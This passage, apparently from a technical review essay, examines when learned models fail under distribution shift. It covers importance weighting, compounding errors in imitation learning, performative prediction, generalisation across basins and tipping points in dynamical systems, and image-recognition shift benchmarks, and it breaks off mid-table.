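Weighting old examples by P_new(x)/P_old(x) works only if P_old(x) is above zero wherever P_new(x) is. For a model trained only on adults and used on children, the weights would require division by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that without such coverage or further assumptions, even unlimited old data may not give the right value for the new error.

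Thin coverage is nearly as bad. Suppose that 2 of the 1,000 old patients were children and that half of the new patients are. Each of the two children gets a weight of 250, and each adult about 0.5. By a common measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted records then carry about as much information as 8 records from the new hospital.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a guarantee for reweighting that holds if the average squared weight is finite, even when individual weights are unbounded. They also showed how reweighting can fail when this average is infinite. Their old and new data each came from two bell-shaped clusters, so every region had some chance of appearing in both. When the old clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the new ones, the reweighted model's error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training examples, because a few points in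 the tails received enormous weights and dominated the training. When the old clusters were 0.75 times as wide, the model learned fairly quickly.

Reweighting can also do harm if the shift is of another kind. In two examples from Ben-David and colleagues, given here with round numbers, the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The model may use only one cut-off, with label 1 below it and 0 above. The best cut-off on the old data is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. The new inputs all lie above 0.9. Under covariate shift their label is 1, so the unweighted model is always wrong and the reweighted one, which moves its cut-off to 1, is always right. If a concept shift has instead changed those labels to 0, the learner has the same data but the results are reversed.

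Recent theory deals mostly with estimating the weights, which users do not know in practice. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the earlier work assumed either that the weights had an upper limit or that the user knew them exactly. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) derives error rates for the corresponding problem under label shift when the outcome is continuous, such as a temperature. Another option is to raise each weight to a power below 1, which reduces the largest weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the user seldom knows, including the noise and the severity of the shift. All of these methods still need assumptions, and *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) observes that even estimating an average under covariate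 shift has no efficient solution in full generality.

Instead of using weights, some developers train a model to transform old and new inputs until the two sets look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the transformed inputs match and the error on the old data is small, but the model still fails on the new data. For example, the transformation can match one hospital's sick patients with the other's healthy patients.

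The first claim is that accuracy falls when conditions change, and these results show only that it can. They provide little support for the fourth claim, because although a mechanistic model could supply the missing assumption about children, for instance through known physiology, a few hundred labelled records of children could also supply it.

### Errors that accumulate when a model acts

The shifts so far came from outside the model, but a model that acts can also cause a shift through its own mistakes. For example, a driving model trained by imitation may disagree with the human driver on a fraction ε of the road views in an open-loop test. When the model controls the car in a closed loop, its mistakes can lead to views that the driver never encountered, where its error rate may be much higher.

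Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. If a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner meets only situations in which its error rate averages ε. So it has T chances of a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the added cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. But 100 steps can't cost more than 100 in any case, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual number of bad steps depends on what happens after a mistake:

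| After a mistake | Expected bad steps in 100 |
|---|---|
| The next step is back to normal | 1 |
| All later outputs are inverted until the next mistake | 28.7 |
| Every later step is bad | 37.2 |

The middle row follows from a formula that Matti Kääriäinen published in 2006. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite it as proof that quadratic growth can occur. The growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, the expected number of bad steps is 4.9 in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of bad steps.

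Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a model trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The model performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking over for part of the time.
3. The expert marks the right action for every situation that came up.
4. The new examples join the old ones, and a new model trains on all of them.

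The developers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the model that does best in validation. After enough rounds, at least one of the models has an added cost of at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, uTε is 1 if a mistake spoils one step and 5 if it spoils five.

The guarantee requires the expert to label situations that a partly trained model has reached through its mistakes, and letting the model reach them may be dangerous outside a simulator. The new formula's ε is instead the error of the best single model on all the situations collected, and it may be higher than 0.01 if the mistakes are hard to recover from. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, as when a car leaves a mountain road, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

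DAgger is evidence against the third claim, at least for imitation learning. Each training example is still a single situation paired with the right action, with no history. DAgger changes only where the examples come from, and that is enough to make the bound linear. The trouble in this setting therefore comes from situations missing from the training data rather than from a lack of context within each example.

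Plain imitation may also be better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a learner needs, instead of taking its error per step as given. Leaving out constants, the older analysis limits the added cost to T² · ln(M)/n, where M is the number of candidate models and n the number of complete demonstrations. With a million candidates and 1,380 demonstrations, ln(M)/n is 0.01, which gives 100 again for a run of 100 steps. Foster and colleagues proved a limit of T · ln(M)/n, or 1, on four conditions:

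- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
- One of the candidate models matches the expert exactly.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The same model, with the same parameters, acts at every step.

They analyze whole runs. If the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run is about 0.01, and a departure causes a loss of at most 100, the expected loss is at most about 1. If there were instead an independent 1% chance of a mistake at every step, 63% of 100-step runs would contain one. The quadratic term returns if the developers train a separate model for every step. It also returns in the worst case when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger requires.

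In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the run, once rewards were put on a common scale. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet elsewhere. A human driver reacts to sounds and to other drivers' faces, and if the recorded input leaves these out, no candidate model matches the driver. Missing context can therefore violate a condition of the proof, but this does not demonstrate that it causes failure.

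### Models that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, introduced the usual formalization of this problem, in which D(θ) is the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is stable if it minimizes expected loss on the distribution that its use produces. Retraining on fresh data would then leave it unchanged.

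Take a navigation service that announces one number, the travel time θ on a certain road. Drivers respond, and the average time becomes a + bθ. If a high announcement sends drivers elsewhere, b is negative. Suppose that the service measures error by the squared difference, so that each retraining sets θ to the latest average:

θ_next = a + bθ

A stable announcement satisfies θ = a + bθ, so it equals a/(1 − b). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this point by b. The distance shrinks toward zero if b is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if b is outside that range. In the table, the first announcement is 22 minutes, and a is set so that the stable point is always 20.

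| Response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −0.5, a = 30 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| b = −1.5, a = 50 | 22 | 17 | 24.5 | 13.3 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| b = 1.5, a = −10 | 22 | 23 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 30.1 | 35.2 |

The last row applies to a self-reinforcing forecast, such as a forecast of bank withdrawals that frightens depositors. At b = −1 the announced forecast alternates between two values forever, and at b = 1 there is usually no stable point. Real responses level off eventually, so the divergence would stop, though not necessarily at a useful value.

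A test on held-out data would miss the problem. In the middle row, the service announces 22 minutes, observes an average of 17 and retrains. The new model's average prediction is exactly right on held-out trips from the same period. But when the service announces 17, the average rises to 24.5, so the prediction is off by 7.5 minutes. The next model also passes its test, and its prediction is off by 11.3 minutes once the service announces it.

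Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. The loss must curve upward everywhere at a rate of at least γ, and its slope must change by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters. A change of one unit in θ must also move the distribution by at most s, measured by how far one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable point if s is less than γ/β. For squared error, γ and β are equal and s is the size of b, which gives the condition in the example. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge when any of these conditions is missing.

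The imaginary hospital whose alarms prompt treatment does not meet the conditions, because its rule jumps between alarm and silence. While the alarm is in use, treatment makes silence the more accurate rule, but once the hospital switches to silence, the alarm becomes more accurate again, so retraining alternates between the two forever. Accuracy is the wrong target here, since the alarm halves the number of deteriorations. Real clinical predictions have the same problem when they alter treatment.

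In the travel-time example, data alone are enough to fix the problem. Moving only halfway to each new average makes the middle row converge, because each step multiplies the distance from the stable point by −0.25 instead of −1.5. This does not help in the last row, where any step towards the new average leads away from the stable point. A service that records its own announcements can do better in both rows. From the pairs (22, 17) and (17, 24.5), it can calculate that b = −1.5 and a = 50, and go straight to 20. With real data, the service would need more than two announcements, because the data would be noisy and the response might not be a straight line.

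Feedback thus makes matters worse under measurable conditions, which supports a limited form of the second claim. This does not support the fourth claim, because a mechanistic forecast whose constants analysts refit every month would go through the same rounds.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, classifies feedback loops to explain how they amplify bias over time. In one familiar loop, a model's decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees, as well as the outcomes themselves. Cortes and colleagues mention lenders, who learn whether a customer defaults only if they granted the loan. If a lender rejects everyone below some score, its next training set contains no outcomes for those people, and reweighting cannot recover the missing outcomes.

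### Learned components in a control loop

A related line of work asks how much a learned controller depends on the accidents of its training data. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, imagines two copies of the same system, whose controllers trained on datasets that differ in one example out of N. The difference in loss after any number of steps is at most

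κ · ζ · G

where ζ is the most that the swapped example can change the controller's output, κ is how steeply the loss varies with the system's state, and G is the most by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. For several common learning methods ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so more data make the controller less dependent on any one example. G depends on the dynamics.

A one-variable system shows how much G matters. Suppose that at every step the loop multiplies any existing difference by q and the swapped example changes the state by another 0.001. If q is 0.9, the difference never exceeds 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01. If q is 0.99, the limit is 0.1. If q is 1.05, the difference grows without limit and reaches about 2.6 after 100 steps. The same learned component, with the same held-out error, can therefore be harmless in one loop and disastrous in another, which is an instance of Leveson's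 point about components and systems.

Fabiani tested the idea in a simulation of an unstable system. A conventional linear controller kept the system steady, while a learned component imitated an expert's extra corrections. As the number of training examples, N, rose from 25 to 1,000, the effect of replacing one example fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, as did the difference between the two copies after 40 steps.

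The theorem does not cover distribution shift, because it assumes that the training examples are i.i.d. and that the replacement example comes from the same distribution. Fabiani points out that a controller in use operates in states that the loop produces, which may differ from the training states, so a small training error does not guarantee good behaviour. A separate guarantee would have to cover the controller's error in those states.

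### Upper bounds and typical cases

Nearly all these results are upper bounds, but critics sometimes treat them as forecasts. An upper bound of 58.5% held at a hospital where the actual error was 12.5%, and it would also have held if the error had fallen to zero. A rising bound does not show that the error is rising either. In the hospital with label shift, the bound on the new data is 34.8%, more than four times the old error, but the actual error fell.

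When theorists call a bound tight, they mean only that in at least one problem the error comes close to the bound or grows at the same rate. The problem that shows Ross and Bagnell's bound to be tight may have little in common with driving on a road where the driver can steer back to the middle of the lane. How often real systems resemble that problem has to be measured.

Comparing two methods by their upper bounds is risky for the same reason. Foster and colleagues found that much of the gap between the quadratic bound for plain imitation and the linear bound for DAgger came from the choice of loss and the proof method. For more than a decade, that gap had seemed to show that learners need corrections from an expert. Under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in the worst case than plain imitation with the logarithmic loss. They still think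 that consulting the expert often helps in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

Impossibility theorems, by contrast, prove that a method must fail in some cases. But Ben-David and colleagues choose the labelling in their proof to defeat the particular method. They also note that learning across different distributions clearly works in practice, for both animals and machines. The same caution applies to a later impossibility result for systems with several regimes, because its practical relevance depends largely on whether real systems meet its assumptions.

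## Proofs and simulations for systems with several stable regimes

A system with one variable illustrates the impossibility result for systems with several regimes. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 it is 0.375, so x rises, and at x = 2 it is −6, so x falls. x approaches 1 from any positive starting value and −1 from any negative one. If x starts at exactly 0, it stays there until a disturbance, however small, sends it toward 1 or −1.

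An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the attractors are 1 and −1, and zero separates their basins. A system with at least two attractors is multistable. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle. In one model of a nerve cell, for example, the cell can either rest or fire repeatedly under the same conditions. In a chaotic system, the attractor is a set of paths that never exactly repeat.

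A tipping point is a value of some outside condition at which a small further change alters the system's long-run behaviour. Adding a constant push h gives dx/dt = x − x³ + h. As h rises from zero, the lower attractor moves up from −1 and the dividing point moves down from 0. They meet at about −0.58 when h reaches about 0.385, then vanish. A system that had been resting at the lower attractor moves to the only one left, near 1.15. Returning h to zero does not bring the system back to −1, because it is now in the upper basin.

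Small errors can also grow large when they move a system into a different basin. With h at zero and x at 0.01, a prediction that is too low by 0.02 puts the system in the wrong basin, and the rest of the rollout leads to −1 instead of 1. The error grows a hundredfold even though this system is not chaotic. This supports the part of the second claim about accumulating errors.

Suppose that someone has recorded trajectories only from starts above zero. These trajectories never cross zero, so the true equation fits them no better than a law that is x − x³ above zero and x + x²/3 below it. The two halves of this second law join smoothly, but every negative start leads to −3. More data from above zero cannot show which law is right. This is covariate shift without any overlap, like the hospital model trained on adults and used on children.

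If the speed is known to have the form a + bx + cx² + dx³, four exact measurements are enough to find the constants. At x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the speeds are 0.375, 0, −1.875 and −6, and the only solution is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −1. The speed is therefore x − x³, which implies an attractor at −1 even though nobody has observed the system near it.

However, assuming the wrong functional form can give badly wrong predictions. Without the cubic term, the curve through the first three measurements is −0.75 + 3.75x − 3x². This model correctly has an attractor at 1, but it predicts that every trajectory starting below 0.25 goes to minus infinity.

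### Two theorems about data from one basin

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved general versions of both results. One theorem covers models that can represent any smooth law of motion, as large neural networks approximately can. If a system is multistable and the training data leave out at least one basin, infinitely many such models have zero error on the observed basins and an error above some fixed amount on the rest. The theorem requires that the unseen region not be one where trajectories from every small area eventually reach every other, and systems with separate resting points easily meet this requirement. The result holds for any loss function.

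Göring and colleagues measure error by long-run behaviour. They compare how much time the true system and the model spend in each part of the space of possible states, and check whether both end up in the same kind of attractor at nearly the same place. If a model misses an attractor, its error is proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

The theorem proves that some models that fit the data perfectly are bad, but not that training will select a bad one, since the true law also fits the data perfectly.

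The contrasting theorem concerns methods that start from a list of candidate terms. The best known is SINDy, short for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics, which Steven Brunton and colleagues published in 2016. It works in three steps:

1. The user estimates each variable's speed of change from the recorded trajectory.
2. The user chooses a library of terms that might appear in the equations, such as x, x², xy or cos x.
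3. A regression finds the combination of terms that best reproduces the speeds, while setting as many coefficients as possible to zero.

Göring and colleagues proved that if the library contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin is normally enough to recover the whole system, including unobserved basins, as long as the trajectory does not satisfy an equation made up of the library's own terms. For example, on a trajectory around the circle x² + y² = 1, the regression cannot distinguish the constant 1 from x² + y². Data recorded from the one-variable system after it has settled at 1 have the same defect, because x, x² and x³ are then all equal. Users can check for this defect with a short matrix calculation.

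Including every conceivable term does not solve this, because many combinations of terms from a very large library fit the data, and the problem becomes underdetermined again. Göring and colleagues think the polynomials common in such libraries are at best a convenient simplification for the climate or the brain. They also note that SINDy fails on many datasets measured from complex systems.

Together the theorems support a weak form of the fourth claim. Data from one basin determine behaviour in another only when combined with some assumption. A full mechanistic model can supply that assumption, but SINDy requires only the right list of candidate terms, and finds from data which terms matter and what their constants are.

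### What trained models do in the second basin

To see which solutions training selects, Göring and colleagues simulated the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. With position x and speed y, its equations are

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

The ball comes to rest at x ≈ 3.16 or x ≈ −3.16. The researchers trained three kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin: a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step; a neural ODE, a network that learns the speeds; and a reservoir computer, a fixed random network with a trained output layer. They trained each kind 50 times and tested the models from a grid of starting points across both basins. The models reproduced the first basin but failed to generalise to the second.

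When the training data came from both basins, all three kinds of model learned both attractors with very small errors, so the models were not too simple for the task. More data from the first basin alone did not help the recurrent networks, whose errors levelled off at a high value. SINDy recovered both basins when its library included the cubic term. The training examples were whole trajectories containing every variable of the system, but they lacked data from the other regime, so these results are evidence against the third claim.

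Göring and colleagues also took 20 recurrent networks that already handled both basins and retrained each 20 times on the first basin alone. The error on the first basin stayed much the same, but the error on the second rose about 20-fold. A larger simulation based on a simplified atmosphere gave a similar result. Updating a good model only on recent data from one regime may therefore erase what it learned about another, and a test on recent data would not reveal the loss.

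They attribute this behaviour to how networks are trained, which is by starting from random weights and changing them step by step to reduce the loss. With the small starting weights that developers normally use, the untrained networks had a single resting point. Larger starting weights produced several attractors or cycles, but those networks were almost impossible to train.

The loss also does little to make training preserve a second attractor. At the weights that handled both basins, the researchers measured how the loss curved in about 500 directions. With data from both basins, it curved upward in 172 directions, which tends to hold the weights in place, and was flat in 182. With data from one basin, it curved upward in only 103 and was flat in 311. The weights could then drift in ways that ruined predictions in the second basin without raising the loss in the first. Gradient-based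 training also tends to end in wide valleys of the loss, and networks that had learned both basins lay in narrower valleys than networks that had learned only one.

This explanation does not cover reservoir computers, since linear regression finds their best output layer directly. Their failure also depends on the set-up. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained reservoir computers on one basin of the same Duffing system, with the same constants and no built-in equations. The models correctly predicted that a second attractor existed, where it was, and that it was a resting point. Norton and colleagues also studied a magnetic pendulum and report that reservoir computers can recover even unseen basins with fractal-like shapes.

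Any of several differences between the two set-ups could explain the opposite results. Norton and colleagues used ten training trajectories instead of four, added noise to the training data and penalised large output weights. They also gave the model the first ten observations of each test trajectory, whereas Göring and colleagues gave it only one. The Duffing system is probably also a favourable case, because its two basins are mirror images.

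Norton and colleagues' success is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that wrong models exist. But their result contradicts the stronger statement in Göring and colleagues' abstract that black-box methods without suitable built-in structure generally cannot learn a model that generalises. Together, the studies suggest that a model fitted to one basin may be right about another, but is not guaranteed to be.

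### Predicting past a tipping point

A system can also enter an unseen regime because a condition such as h has changed. If the model does not receive h as an input, this is concept shift. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on many versions of one system, each with a different value of a control parameter p. Training gives each version its own number l, called a feature, and every weight in the network is a constant plus l times another constant. The learned features often follow p closely, so extending the curve that relates l to p gives a model for a value of p outside the training range.

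In earlier work, such models usually needed new data once the regime changed. Trede and colleagues identified three structural causes.

First, the feature can alter every weight, while a real control parameter usually affects only a few interactions. A weight that should stay constant may acquire a slight dependence on l, too weak to matter during training. Outside the training range, the resulting error grows in proportion to p and can make a stable state appear unstable. The proposed remedy combines a sparsity penalty, which pushes unnecessary dependences on l towards zero, with a limit on how many independent patterns of change l can produce.

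The second cause is that one feature controls both where a resting point lies and how fast the system returns to it. The two can scale differently. In dx/dt = px − x³, the upper resting point lies at √p, and small disturbances around it decay at rate 2p. When p goes from 1 to 4, the position doubles from 1 to 2, but the rate quadruples from 2 to 8. Trede and colleagues proved that for common network designs, a model whose weights all depend on a single feature in this way cannot match both trends far outside the training range. Adding more features without restriction brings back the first problem. They therefore split the feature in two. One part affects only the weights that determine local rates, and the other affects only the terms that shift the whole pattern of motion.

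The third cause affects models that predict in fixed time steps. If dx/dt = −px, a step of length 0.1 multiplies x by exp(−0.1p), which is nonlinear in p. A model whose weights depend linearly on p might multiply by 1 − 0.1p instead. At p = 1 the two factors are 0.905 and 0.9, but at p = 10 they are 0.368 and 0. Neither remedy removes this mismatch, though neural ODEs avoid it because they learn dx/dt directly.

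For models with fixed steps, Trede and colleagues derived a formula for the range in which the leading part of this error stays below a chosen tolerance. In the example, that part is (0.1p)²/2, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows p up to 2. A step one tenth as long would allow p up to 20. The formula covers only the third cause, so a prediction inside the range can still be wrong for other reasons.

Lorenz-63, one of two standard systems used to test the remedies, is a three-variable simplification of atmospheric convection. The training data came from 16 values of its parameter ρ between 5 and 22.5, where the system settles at one of two fixed points. The test extended to ρ = 35, past the onset of chaos at about 24. The unrestricted neural ODEs failed at this transition, while those with the sparsity and pattern limits followed the true behaviour far beyond it. At ρ = 29, the restricted recurrent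 network reproduced the chaotic attractor, while the unrestricted one wrongly settled at a fixed point.

The Selkov system describes oscillations in how cells break down sugar. The models were trained on values of its parameter b from 0.8 to 1.1, where the system settles to a steady state. It oscillates when b is between about 0.42 and 0.79, and settles again below that range. Models with split features predicted both transitions, even though the training data contained no sustained oscillation. Models with one feature, or with two unrestricted features, did much worse.

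Splitting and sparsity are not interchangeable. For Selkov, splitting produced most of the improvement, and sparsity brought no consistent further gain. For Lorenz-63, splitting alone was insufficient, and combining it with sparsity gave the lowest error.

These results count against the strongest form of the fourth claim, because learned models crossed tipping points without being given the system's equations. But the results depend on the control parameter entering the equations in a simple, essentially linear way and affecting few interactions, which is true of many textbook systems but perhaps not of a hospital or a market. The models also had data from 15 or 16 settings of the parameter. In the tests, the researchers fitted the curve for the features to known parameter values, then extended it to new values that were also known. A user who does not know which condition is drifting, or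 how far it will go, would have a harder task.

### Chaos inside a familiar regime

A chaotic system can stay in one regime indefinitely, although critics often present chaos as the main obstacle to learning. Chaos means that small differences between two starting points grow exponentially. For Lorenz-63 in its usual chaotic setting, the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.87 per unit of time. An error of 0.001 would reach 1 after about 7.9 units if nothing limited its growth. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would delay this by only another 2.6 units. Forecasts made with the exact equations have the same limit. A good model can still reproduce the attractor's shape and how often the system visits each part of it.

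Learned models do this well, even for systems absent from their training data. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos, a model pretrained on about 100 billion observations from many kinds of time series, none of them from simulated chaotic systems. For each of 135 chaotic systems, they gave Chronos 512 points of one variable and had it predict the next 300. "Zero-shot" means that the model received the 512 points as input but was not trained further on them.

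The larger versions of Chronos stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time, the period in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. They did better than most models trained specifically on the same 512 points; the one exception was a network called NBEATS. The larger versions still preserved the approximate shape of the attractor after their detailed forecasts failed. Models trained on more data can predict further ahead.

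Much of this success came from copying. Chronos tended to find an earlier stretch of the record that resembled the latest one and repeat what had followed it. In *Context parroting* (2025), the same researchers turned this into a procedure of a few lines with no training at all:

1. Take the last few points of the record.
2. Find the earlier stretch that resembles them most closely.
3. Copy whatever came next as the forecast.

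Across the 135 systems, this procedure had lower forecast error than every pretrained model tested and matched the attractor better. Copying works because a system that stays on one attractor keeps returning close to its earlier states. But a copy contains only values already in the record, so given a record of dx/dt = x − x³ from above zero, the procedure would never forecast a negative number. A high score on chaotic systems is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform in unseen regimes, since a method that cannot represent those regimes also scores well. In the earlier study by Zhang and Gilpin, Chronos also became steadily less accurate as they made the systems themselves change over time.

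DynaMix, a small model designed for dynamic systems, goes somewhat beyond copying. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) trained it on 34 simulated systems and tested it on 54 others. It combines several small recurrent networks and weights each one at every step based on the record. On Lorenz-63, DynaMix forecasts that started close together diverged at a rate of 0.96, near the true rate of 0.87. Chronos forecasts diverged at a rate of 0.02 because the model produced an almost regular cycle.

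Hemmer and Durstewitz argue that such general forecasting models fail partly because they treat variables that influence one another as separate series. This resembles the third claim. However, Zhang and Gilpin observed that Chronos kept the right relation between two Lorenz variables even when it forecast them separately. Under a theorem by Floris Takens, the recent history of one variable can substitute for unmeasured variables, so history can replace some of the missing context, at least while the system stays in one regime. The copying procedure used one variable at a time and still beat DynaMix, but the test also gave DynaMix one variable at a time, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

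DynaMix also predicted the Selkov cycle correctly from starting points outside the record it had received. This is extrapolation, but to new starting points that lead to the same attractor. Hemmer and Durstewitz report that DynaMix has severe difficulties with tipping points and with data whose statistics change over time, and they say the other pretrained models do too. They suggest adding such systems to the training data. That might help, because DynaMix did worse when they trained it only on systems similar to Lorenz-63.

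### Predicting a whole from its parts

A connected system can enter a regime that none of its parts shows alone. For example, two parts might each halve their value at every step when isolated. If each also receives 0.4 times the other's value, their sum is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and their difference by 0.1. If the connection strengthens from 0.4 to 0.6, the sum grows by 10% per step, so the connected system is unstable even though each part is stable alone. A model trained only on the isolated parts would have no examples of this growth in its training data.

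De Persis and Tesi (2026), in *Machines that Predict Trajectories from Templates*, investigated when stored trajectories are enough to predict new ones. Their method expresses the observed start of a new trajectory as a weighted sum of stored segments and applies the same weights to what followed those segments, without estimating any equations. It can predict a linear system outside the collection exactly only if the system's patterns of growth, decay and oscillation already occur among the stored trajectories. But if the user also specifies how the parts of a system connect, the method can combine the parts' trajectories to predict the whole system, including patterns absent from every part.

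This narrows the third claim, because the training data do not always have to show the whole system in operation. Records of isolated parts can be enough if someone specifies how the parts are connected. But the theory deals mainly with linear systems, which cannot have two separate resting points. De Persis and Tesi extend it only to nonlinear systems whose observed trajectories could also come from a linear system of finite size. The connections are also rarely known or fixed, because organs, traders and drivers change how they respond to one another.

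### How far the simulations reach

Most of these experiments use two or three variables, known equations and data with little or no noise. One learned model that finds an unseen attractor is enough to disprove the claim that no learned model can, but the experiments can't show how often learned models succeed in practice. Failures in such simple systems are stronger evidence about real applications than successes are, because real applications usually add missing variables, measurement errors and uncertainty about how many regimes exist.

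Real records have an advantage over the simulations because noise and outside shocks sometimes push a real system from one basin into another, so a long record may include several regimes. Göring and colleagues found that errors fell quickly once recurrent networks had data from both basins. The difficult case is a regime that has never occurred, or that occurred before anyone kept records.

Researchers have rarely tested that case. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamic systems from data and counted 29 uses of simple chaotic systems, 6 of experimental data and 3 of multistable systems. Tests on measured data do not necessarily fill the gap. Hemmer and Durstewitz applied DynaMix to real series, but mainly ones with fairly stable statistics. Its average error was about half that of Chronos for soil temperature and about twice that of Chronos for road traffic. The atmosphere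 provides a harder test, because forecasters can compare predictions of record-breaking events with what happened.

Simulations also make comparisons too favourable to mechanistic models. SINDy recovered the Duffing system from a library that contained the right terms, which the researchers knew because they had written the equations. Nobody has such a list for a city or a brain. The real advantage of a mechanistic model is that its terms can come from evidence other than the system's past behaviour. Engineers can measure how a material behaves at a temperature that the finished machine has never reached, and climate modellers can build in conservation laws that hold in any climate. A model fitted only to the machine's past operation lacks this information unless its developers add it.

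## Benchmarks that test models on shifted datasets

Unlike most of those simulations, real data have noise and missing variables. A shift benchmark is a fixed collection of data, usually real, with one part for training and a different part for testing, so researchers can compare many models on the same shift. Its builders obtain the shifted part by repeating the original data collection, distorting the original data, or holding back data from other places or later dates.

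### Repeating the original collection

ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the main test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 images. They made a new test set in much the same way for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and then tested a decade's worth of models on both new test sets.

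Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this drop, since it would move a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. The results also count against the idea that developers had tuned their models to the old test sets over the years, because later models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

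Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched the old ones. Yet *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), reports that people can do equally well on both sets. The drop in the models' scores therefore counts as brittleness, even though Recht and colleagues had tried to avoid any shift.

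### Distorting the original data

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's test photographs and altered them by computer. The result, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption, such as blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions. For each type, the score is

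corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels)

AlexNet is an early image network that serves as a yardstick, because some corruptions hide more than others.

Suppose that AlexNet misclassifies 80% of foggy pictures, averaged over the five severity levels, and a newer model misclassifies 60%. The newer model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%. On clean pictures, AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% and the newer model 23.9%, so fog adds 36.5 percentage points of error to the first and 36.1 to the second. The newer model's advantage in fog therefore comes almost entirely from its better accuracy on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in a network called ResNet-50. Its average corruption error was 76.7%, but corruption added about as much error to it as to AlexNet.

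Later models did improve. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a family of image models Meta trained on pictures without captions or labels was more robust to ImageNet-C's distortions than the other leading models in the comparison. Researchers still use this kind of test, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) applies the CIFAR-10 version to models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, a good score shows robustness only to the distortions in the test, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no partly hidden, displaced or rotated objects.

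### Other places and later dates

Models that are robust to artificial distortions are not always robust to natural shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore collects ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications, such as a new hospital, camera or country. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) covers natural shifts over time, with six tasks in which models train on earlier years and are tested on later ones. The table gives some results for ordinary empirical risk minimisation.

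| Task | What is new in the test | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
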